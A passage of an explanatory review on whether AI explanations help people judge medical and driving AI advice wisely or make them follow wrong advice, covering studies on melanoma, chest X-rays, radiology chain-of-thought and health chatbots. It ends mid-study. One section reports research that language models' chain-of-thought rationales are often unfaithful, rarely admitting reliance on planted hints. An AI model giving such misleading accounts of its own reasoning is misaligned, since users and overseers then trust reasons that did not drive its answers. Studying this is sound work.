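# Do explanations make people trust AI advice wisely or follow it too readily? Evidence from medicine and self-driving cars

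## What do trust, reliance and explanation mean in these studies?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that suggests a diagnosis or drives a car can come with an explanation, which is a picture, sentence or display meant to show why the system gave its answer or made its manoeuvre. Developers add explanations so that people can judge a system whose inner workings they cannot see. Researchers have run many experiments to test whether explanations help people judge these systems better.

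The results conflict. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) found that dermatologists trusted a melanoma classifier more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when its output came with explanations. But *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) found that written explanations made members of the public more likely to follow a skin-lesion classifier whether it was right or wrong.

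Both findings can be true because the dermatologists' higher trust is an attitude, while the public's deference is behaviour, and one can change without the other. We can't judge whether either is good or bad until we know how often the system errs.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Much of this research takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. They define trust as a person's attitude that someone or something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following or rejecting advice, or leaving the automation running or switching it off.

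Lee and See describe several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude of trust, the attitude shapes an intention, and circumstances determine whether the intention becomes an action. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the opposite case of a customer who distrusts the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Some authors define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which brings it closer to action. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses this definition but, like Lee and See, treats acting on advice as separate from trust.

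Experimenters usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to rate four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. They measured reliance by people's choices. Questionnaire scores and choices tend to correlate only moderately (0.43 in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

More trust is an improvement only if the system is capable enough to justify it. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a malfunctioning navigation system too much and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who trusted automated controllers too little, rejected them and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See draw a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis.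 Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and leads to misuse, while distrust lies below it and leads to disuse. An explanation that raises trust moves a person up the graph, which would have helped the mill operators but made the crew's overtrust worse.

Trust that is calibrated on average is not enough for a person to tell which advice is wrong. The classifier that Xu and colleagues showed to the public was right on 10 of every 12 images, but a person whose trust matched that record exactly would still not know which two it had got wrong. Lee and See use the word specificity for trust that follows how well a system performs from one function or moment to the next. An explanation of a single case could in principle make trust more specific by giving people a reason to believe the system in that case or to doubt it. If it only raises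 trust in every case, a statement of the system's track record might have done as well.

### Counting good and bad reliance

A person relies on AI appropriately if they follow its advice when it is correct and override it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. A common cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

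These definitions don't separate following wrong advice from making the same mistake independently. Suppose a doctor and an AI independently make the same wrong diagnosis. Many studies would count the doctor's final answer as overreliance because it agrees with the wrong advice, even though the advice changed nothing. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 count overreliance this way, while another 10 use a stricter method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of overreliance for identical behaviour.

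In the stricter method each person records an answer alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. The only cases that count are those where one of the two, person or AI, started out right and the other wrong. Schemmer and colleagues compute two ratios from them:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
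- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Each runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both.

An invented example shows why both measures are needed. In 20 of 100 cases, the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. In another 10, the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. Nothing changes in the other 70. When the AI gives its answer without an explanation, relative AI reliance is 0.75 and relative self-reliance is 0.40. Adding an explanation raises relative AI reliance to 0.90 but lowers relative self-reliance to 0.20.

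| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome | Cases, bare recommendation | Cases, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Error corrected | 15 | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 5 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Held firm | 4 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 6 | 8 |

The explanation corrects three more answers (20 × 0.15) and spoils two more (10 × 0.20), so accuracy rises by one case in a hundred. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would count this as a success and miss the one-third rise in overreliance. If the two newly spoiled answers are missed melanomas and the three corrected ones are harmless moles, the explanation does more harm than good.

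Whether an explanation raises or lowers accuracy also depends on how many cases have misleading advice. With 15 such cases instead of 10, the same change in behaviour would gain three correct answers and lose three. With 20, the net result would be one fewer correct answer. An explanation can therefore look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another, even if it affects people in the same way.

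Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios in an experiment with 200 people, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes with advice from an AI that was, by design, right on half of the 16 reviews. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. Average trust hardly moved, from 4.45 to 4.40 out of 7, even though behaviour changed. They conclude that people were not merely following the AI more often. That may be right, but each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so the experiment could have missed a real fall of several points in self-reliance.

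*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a pattern closer to the invented example. Explanations that included example cases led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only marked influential features. They also led to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%.

A combined score for appropriate decisions can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI is right more often than wrong, following it more often will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations moved people towards the AI's answer about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases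 without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

Neither ratio can be applied directly to driving, because drivers don't record an initial answer before the car acts. In an automated car, relying on the system means leaving it in control. Drivers overrely when they leave it in control as it is about to make a mistake, and underrely when they take the wheel from a system that was driving adequately.

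### What counts as an explanation

Xu and colleagues compared four displays, including the two explanation techniques most common in dermatology. The first showed only the model's recommendation and its confidence in that recommendation. The second added a heat map, which colours the regions of the photograph that most raised the model's score for its chosen label, but doesn't show which features of the skin in those regions mattered. The third, a similar-case display, showed earlier images with the same label as the prediction, so a false prediction of melanoma appeared beside images of real melanomas. The fourth gave a written rationale, a few sentences naming features of the lesion that support the label.

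The highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment are the text equivalent of a heat map. They come from a method called LIME, which removes words from the text, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to those changes. The formula approximates how the model behaves on that review and close variants of it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such an approximation may misdescribe the model.

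The same type of explanation can have different effects. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies of explanations that marked which features of a case influenced the AI's advice. Two found that these explanations made reliance more appropriate, two found that they made it less appropriate, and one found no effect.

Written rationales also differ in what they explain. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI fact-checker and compared two kinds of explanation. One gave reasons for the AI's verdict, and the other gave reasons for its level of certainty, such as disagreement between two of its sources. Only the explanation of certainty is meant to show readers when to be careful.

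A chain-of-thought explanation is a step-by-step written rationale, produced by a language model, that leads to its answer. Like any written rationale, it may not be an accurate record of the model's thinking, even though it looks like one. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, one model classified the image and a different one, OpenAI's GPT-4V, then wrote the reasons, so the text could not report how the classifier had reached its label.

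A model's explanation of its own answer does not reliably show how it reached that answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it truthfully reflects the model's internal reasoning, and tests three leading commercial models on medical tasks. One test removes from the question something that the model's chain of thought cited as a reason. If the answer stays the same, the cited reason probably did not affect it. The paper reports that the models' explanations were systematically unfaithful. Other researchers have planted hints in questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites results in which models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

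The reasons given with a correct answer may also be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect how the model reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 questions from a medical-licensing benchmark and found that models can answer consistently, and even agree with one another, while supplying their reasoning after the fact. An unfaithful explanation may still be useful if it points to something the reader can check, such as an irregular border on a mole. Readers who can't make that check can judge the explanation only by its fluency, which is persuasive in itself.

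In cars, the explanation is often a spoken message. An action message describes what the car is doing ("car is braking"), and a reason message explains why ("obstacle ahead"). Papers often call these "how" or "what" messages and "why" messages. This section includes action messages because researchers test them as explanations of the car's behaviour, even though they give no reason. Dashboard displays give similar information visually, for example by showing the vehicles and pedestrians that the car has detected or the path it is about to take.

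### Who is in the car

How a person can use such a message depends on their role. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard classification, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). For explanations, the important part is how each level divides the driving between the person and the system.

SAE Update (2021) calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems". The car may steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to correct the car at any moment. To do this, the driver needs to know what the system has missed. If a cyclist ahead is missing from the dashboard display, the driver has a strong reason to take the wheel. But checking the display takes the driver's eyes off the road.

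From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is engaged. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to resume control (a takeover) if the system requests it. That person may have been reading a minute earlier. A short explanation of the hazard could help them look in the right place, but a long one would use up the seconds they have to react.

At Levels 4 and 5 the system does not depend on anyone in the car to take over, so the person can be just a passenger. An explanation may calm or alarm passengers and affect whether they ride again, but they don't have to catch the car's mistakes. A rise in passengers' trust after reason messages is therefore weak evidence that the same messages would help a supervising driver, whose safety may depend on trusting the car a little less at the right moment.

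## Do explanations lead patients and the public to follow wrong medical advice?

Someone who shows an AI a photograph of a mole at home is, like the driver supervising a Level 2 car, the only person there to catch the system's mistakes. But most people know far less about moles than about driving, so they depend more on the system's advice. To test whether an explanation helps or misleads them, researchers have to give some people advice with an explanation and others the same advice without one. Several large studies of the public and medical AI vary something else, such as who appears to give the advice or whether people have an AI at all. They show how readily people accept AI advice and how well they use it, but they can't isolate the effect of an explanation.

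### A test with moles and melanomas

Xu and colleagues made the comparison with 623 people who had no medical training, recruited in spring 2024 through Facebook groups and the research platform Prolific. Each person first read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for recognising melanoma by its asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time. They then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier's record was fixed at ten right and two wrong, which was close to its real accuracy.

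Each person saw the advice in one of the four forms described earlier. The table shows how many percentage points the share of correct answers rose or fell after people saw the advice.

| Form of advice | AI right (10 images) | AI wrong (2 images) | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
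| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the December 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, quotes him giving the two main results in round numbers, as a gain of about 13% when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong.

People followed wrong advice even when it came without an explanation. A wrong recommendation alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points, about 70% of the drop when it came with a written rationale. Adding the rationale gave every 100 people about 48 more correct answers on the images where the AI was right, and about 13 fewer where it was wrong. That balance depends on the AI being right five times out of six.

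The evidence for the added harm is weaker than the table suggests. Neither the extra gain from written text (p = 0.18) nor the extra loss (p = 0.11) is statistically significant on its own, and the 95% confidence interval for the extra loss runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about one point. The difference between the two is significant (p = 0.03), meaning that people's accuracy depended more on whether the AI was right when they had the written rationale than when they had the bare recommendation. This supports the claim that the text made people follow the AI more, but the result would no longer be significant at the usual threshold after a strict correction for comparing three kinds of explanation with the bare recommendation. The same test found no reliable difference from the bare recommendation for heat maps (p = 0.78) or similar cases (p = 0.37).

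The results are uncertain partly because the experiment contained few wrong diagnoses. Only about half of the participants answered before seeing the advice, so the before-and-after comparison for each form of advice probably rests on fewer than 80 people, each of whom saw two wrong diagnoses. The steady worsening down the "AI wrong" column may be real, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

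The overall gain also came almost entirely from harmless moles. With AI advice of any form, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles and by 0.5 points on melanomas, and the melanoma gain could easily be chance. Such advice would spare some people a needless scare or appointment, but it would help find few if any additional cancers.

### What the written text contained

The written rationales were one-sided by design. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4V to explain the classifier's label to a lay person using the ABCDE rule, skipping any criterion without visual evidence, listing only criteria it was certain of, and adding nothing else. They did not ask it for evidence against the label, so when the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V wrote a short argument for the wrong diagnosis.

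In one example, the classifier labelled a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma. The text cited the mole's asymmetry, meaning that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry was on the checklist that participants had just learned, but harmless moles of this type can have it too. According to the preprint, the signs cited in the text were rarely made up, but they were often only partly present or hard to see. A reader who checked the photograph could therefore find some support for the wrong answer.

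These results may not apply to text that also gives reasons for doubt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have produced a confident tone. They also used the first version of each text without revising it.

Three dermatologists scored the explanations for how accurately they described the image and how much they would help with a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people given written text improved by about 9 points more than people shown similar cases, and by 11 to 12 points more than people shown heat maps. When the explanation was good, the three forms did about equally well. Written text was therefore persuasive even when it was poor, but this did no harm in these cases because the AI was right.

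When the AI was wrong, good text appears to have misled people more than good heat maps did. People who read text that the dermatologists had scored highly lost 12 points more than people who saw highly scored heat maps (p = 0.03). With poor explanations, the difference was about 5 points and could have been due to chance. A text can describe a photograph accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis, so a developer could not solve the problem just by removing badly written explanations.

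*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News story about the published article, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint supports a more modest claim, that people did not discount poor text. Its test of whether low quality made text more persuasive relative to similar cases found no reliable effect (p = 0.37).

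### Confidence and deference

Xu and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer. AI advice raised confidence by less than two points on average, and written explanations raised it no more than the bare recommendation did. But when the AI was wrong, confidence predicted accuracy less well among people who had read the explanations than among those who had seen the other displays (p < 0.001). Zewe reports that people with written explanations were more confident about their wrong answers, which would give them less reason to ask a doctor for a second opinion.

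In the preprint, the researchers call this "misplaced trust", but most of their evidence concerns reliance. Although they asked people to rate statements such as "I can trust AI system", they used the answers mainly as a statistical control when analysing accuracy. The experiment therefore provides much more evidence about what people did with the advice than about how explanations changed their attitude to the AI.

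The people who most need help may also be the easiest to mislead. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they misjudged both images on which the AI was wrong. Before seeing any advice, these people had been right on 65.8% of images, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. The link is plausible, but part of it comes from the definition, since someone who is bad at judging moles is more likely to get both of those images wrong whether or not they listen to the AI. Written text produced the largest share of deferential people, though its lead over the other forms could be due to chance.

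### Results in favour of explaining

The strongest evidence in favor of explanations comes from the same experiment. People who saw written rationales improved their accuracy the most overall, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for people who saw only the recommendation, although this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Stronger support comes from outside medicine. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants decided whether to accept an AI's solutions to problems. For each problem, they also said whether they knew the answer, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. Those who could not solve a problem were much better at deciding whether to accept the solution when they also saw an explanation, such as the model's reasoning or a summary of it. If explanations simply misled people who lack knowledge, we would expect the opposite.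 These participants may have been able to follow the reasoning for a problem they could not have solved alone. But someone who has spent a few minutes learning about melanoma may have no similar way to check whether a lesion's border is irregular enough to matter.

Explanations can also raise trust without making people feel that they understand a system better. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an experiment with 213 people on Bayesian optimisation, a method in which software suggests which settings to try next. Explanations given as pictures, rules or ordinary language all raised scores on a trust questionnaire, with no reliable difference between the three (p = 0.26). People rated the system as more reliable and competent, but their ratings of how well they understood it and could predict it did not show the same rise.

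Explanations do not always raise trust in health advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested several ways of warning people about the risks of using language models for health information. A mechanistic explanation had no significant effect on people's trust in the models or on their confidence in deciding whether to rely on them. The risk messages did reduce people's preference for language models over ordinary searching for medical questions, by a modest 0.29 standard deviations. These warnings were about language models in general, and an explanation for a particular diagnosis might work differently because it bears directly on whether to accept that diagnosis.

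### How the public judges written medical answers

A chatbot's reply often mixes advice with reasons, so studies of how people judge such replies are relevant even when they do not vary the reasons. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a telemedicine site where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

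Lay readers could not tell the model's answers from the doctors'. In the first of three experiments, each with about 100 people, they identified the source correctly 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance. Yet they rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5, whether they had guessed right or wrong.

In the second experiment, people rated answers without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, they gave high-accuracy AI answers 4.26, low-accuracy AI answers 4.06 and doctors' answers 3.85. They rated their likelihood of following the advice at 4.00, 3.85 and 3.68 respectively, but these differences could be due to chance. Shekar and colleagues conclude that low-accuracy AI answers are dangerous because the public finds them as convincing as a doctor's.

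That conclusion depends on how bad the low-accuracy answers were. An answer was classed as low accuracy even if one physician judged it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which lowered physicians' ratings in another test in the same study. When six other physicians graded the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings for the two did not differ significantly. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been about as good as the doctors' replies, and the public may have been partly right to rate them similarly.

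The third experiment changed only the label. People rated high-accuracy AI answers as more trustworthy when told that a doctor had written them, but this label did not reliably improve ratings of low-accuracy answers. Otherwise the labels had little effect.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) compared the effects of source and message in an experiment with 1,502 American adults. Participants read conversations in which someone asked for health advice. The researchers attributed the replies to a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants rated the nurse's advice as more credible (3.53 out of 5) than the AI nurse's (3.13) or ChatGPT's (3.21). Describing the AI as a medical specialist made no reliable difference.

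The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. In the conversations about cholesterol and chest pain, some people read advice that matched common expectations, such as seeking emergency care for chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as managing acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and the surprising advice 3.12. The gap was 0.48 points for chest pain and 0.20 for cholesterol. The content mattered more than the source when people judged whether the patient should follow the advice.

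The researchers counted people who rejected the surprising advice as underrelying on it. With chest pain, though, their caution is easy to defend, since a needless trip to hospital does much less harm than an untreated heart attack. Landrum and colleagues suggest that surprising but well-founded advice may need more explanation, especially when the stakes are high, but their experiment did not test this. It also contained no wrong advice, so it could not measure overreliance, though the same preference might well lead people to accept wrong advice that matches what they expect.

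People also have expectations about what a medical consultation should look like. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), an exploratory study in urban India, found that people judged chatbots partly by whether they talked like the doctors they knew. Participants also expected a consultation to end in some treatment, and several argued that one without a prescription had little value. Neither expectation is a good test of whether advice is correct, so people could trust bad advice from a chatbot that meets both and distrust a chatbot that rightly recommends no treatment.

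### Whether having an AI improves people's decisions

Two large experiments tested whether AI advice helps people make better decisions by giving some participants an AI and leaving others to use their usual sources. In the first, published in *JAMA Dermatology*, Rory Sayres of Google and colleagues showed 2,345 people photographs of skin conditions and asked them to imagine that the conditions were their own. Lutton (2026) reports in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* that people using web searches and similar tools named the condition correctly in 7.9% of cases, compared with 22.8% for those using an AI app that suggested possible conditions.

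A third group used the same app, but with suggestions that secretly came from panels of dermatologists. People in this group still named the condition correctly in only 36.2% of cases. That was 13.4 points higher, and because the interface had not changed, the gain came from better suggestions alone.

The share of people who felt confident in naming a condition rose 21 points, from 41.2% with the usual tools to 62.3% with the AI, while accuracy rose by only 15 points. The AI did not significantly improve people's knowledge of what to do next. According to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study*, only the dermatologists' suggestions did, and the improvement was small, from 60.10% to 62.95%.

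In the second experiment, people had to describe the problem themselves, and the AI's advantage disappeared. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would, and most used a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

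When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

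Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One model reply correctly advised seeking emergency care, but the other advised lying down in a dark room.

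Even when a model gave the right answer, people often did not use it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. This is partly underreliance, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found with wrong diagnoses of moles. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues' participants saw one diagnosis and could accept or reject it, while people in the conversations had to choose among several. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, and only 34% of these were correct.

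Participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. Of the conditions they listed, 38.7% were correct, compared with 34.0% of those the models suggested. Two people in the close reading seem to have treated the model like a human adviser, and one said it "seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions, which is closer to real checking. The researchers tested these models in autumn 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and make fewer mistakes, which would make the choice easier. Better reasons might also help, but only if they are noticeably weaker when the suggestion is wrong. The written rationales about moles did not give people that signal.

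## Do explanations help clinicians catch an AI's mistakes?

Doctors can check a written rationale against years of training, unlike someone who has just learned the ABCDE rule. Regulators have relied on this ability. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind its output. A clinician who sees bad reasoning should reject the advice.

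An experiment can test whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI's mistakes only if some of the advice is wrong and some clinicians see that advice without an explanation. Most research on the subject measures something else. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, counted 34 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions, and 23 reported a benefit. But only six studies measured effects on safety. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Another review, *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), covered 20 studies of AI for scans done at the bedside or in the clinic. Clinical users saw an explanation in only two, and no study tested whether explanations influenced their decisions.

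### A model that looked at the wrong part of the X-ray

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants an unusually good chance to spot an AI's bad reasoning. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any of which can cause respiratory failure.

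The researchers assigned each clinician two cases to assess alone, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the model biased by age, the maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, so anyone who could read them had evidence that the model was using the wrong information.

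Without AI, clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows by how many percentage points it rose or fell with AI.

| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps may have reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit. The experiment therefore leaves open whether heat maps help against biased advice, but they were not enough to prevent the harm, since clinicians who had them still lost between 4.9 and 13.2 points of accuracy. The small extra gain with the standard model could also be due to chance.

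Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the heat map highlighted areas outside the lungs. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. Their medical training would help them recognise low bone density, but they also needed to know that AI models often learn shortcuts and that a bright patch over the bones might be a sign of one. Each clinician saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

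Other experiments have found that explanations make doctors more accurate, but their main results combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who had explanations reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who had the AI's output alone, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased images and the share of healthy images that a person judges correctly.

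Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from healthy images, where these figures imply that accuracy rose from about 68% to 77%. The averages don't show whether the explanations helped radiologists catch the AI's false alarms or persuaded them to agree when it correctly found no disease.

Results for melanoma are mixed. In a 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists trusted a classifier more when its output came with explanations, but Xu and colleagues cite that study as finding no significant difference in diagnostic performance. *Dermatologist like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) later found that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 points. In the same experiment, dermatologists' eyes fixed on more places when they disagreed with the AI and when the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater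 mental effort. Disagreeing with an AI may take more effort, although a difficult lesion could cause both the disagreement and the effort.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Unlike a heat map, a written rationale tells the clinician why a region matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of that rationale makes a difference. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist typed in diagnoses for 20 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans.

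One group of 24 had no AI. The others received advice that GPT-4 had written in one of three formats:

- **Short answer (24 radiologists):** one diagnosis, with little or no explanation.
- **List (30 radiologists):** five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification.
- **Chain of thought (23 radiologists):** one diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

The short answer comes closest to a bare recommendation, but it often included a brief rationale and averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the chain-of-thought explanation.

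The formats differed in their diagnoses as well as their reasons. One patient had been blind in her right eye for years before it became painful. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. The chain-of-thought explanation reached this diagnosis from the long blindness, the mass and its spread, while the list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma.

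The next table shows GPT-4's accuracy in each format, how much more accurate the radiologists were than the group without AI, and how often their diagnoses matched GPT-4's. The ranges cover advice with correct and with incorrect explanations.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain (points) | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
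| List | 65% (first entry) | +2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the chain-of-thought group was significantly more accurate than the group without AI. It also beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list group by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

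The figures for wrong diagnoses support that conclusion only when step-by-step reasons are compared with the list. Compared with the short answer, step-by-step reasons did not make radiologists any better at rejecting wrong advice. They followed a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases with the step-by-step reasons and in about 28% with the short answer.

The step-by-step explanation's advantage over the short answer probably came from cases where GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 15 when they asked only for a diagnosis. The extra correct answer could add up to five percentage points to the radiologists' accuracy, if they would otherwise have missed that case. The radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often when they had the longer explanation. This was bound to help, because GPT-4 alone was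 more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's varying accuracy in two ways, with different results. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the short answer (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5). But when they kept only cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, the chain of thought had no significant advantage. Radiologists' accuracy on those cases was about 94% with the chain of thought, 96% with the list and 90% with the short answer. They were unlikely to score this highly unless most of the advice was right, so this comparison provides little evidence about how they handle mistakes.

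When another analysis held constant the length of the advice, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took, the chain of thought led the short answer by only 2.5 points. This test may be too strict, since extra length is part of what a step-by-step explanation provides. Still, the result leaves open whether the steps themselves helped or whether any longer text would have done as well.

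The evidence that lists are harmful also needs careful interpretation. GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases, and in three of those the right one was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. That is plausible, but the list contained different mistakes from the other formats. "Metastatic carcinoma" was close to the truth for the woman with melanoma, and a nearly correct diagnosis is easier to accept than one that doesn't fit. The radiologists also didn't record their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some who "followed" a wrong one might have reached it unaided.

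The groups were also small, and 42 of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part did not finish. If radiologists given one format were more likely to drop out, the remaining groups may have differed in skill.

### Text, heat maps or both

The short-answer and chain-of-thought groups made only about 210 diagnoses between them when the advice was wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) collected roughly 2,000 judgements on wrong advice, so it is a much better test of whether explanations expose mistakes. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 chest X-rays. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants then said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or absent.

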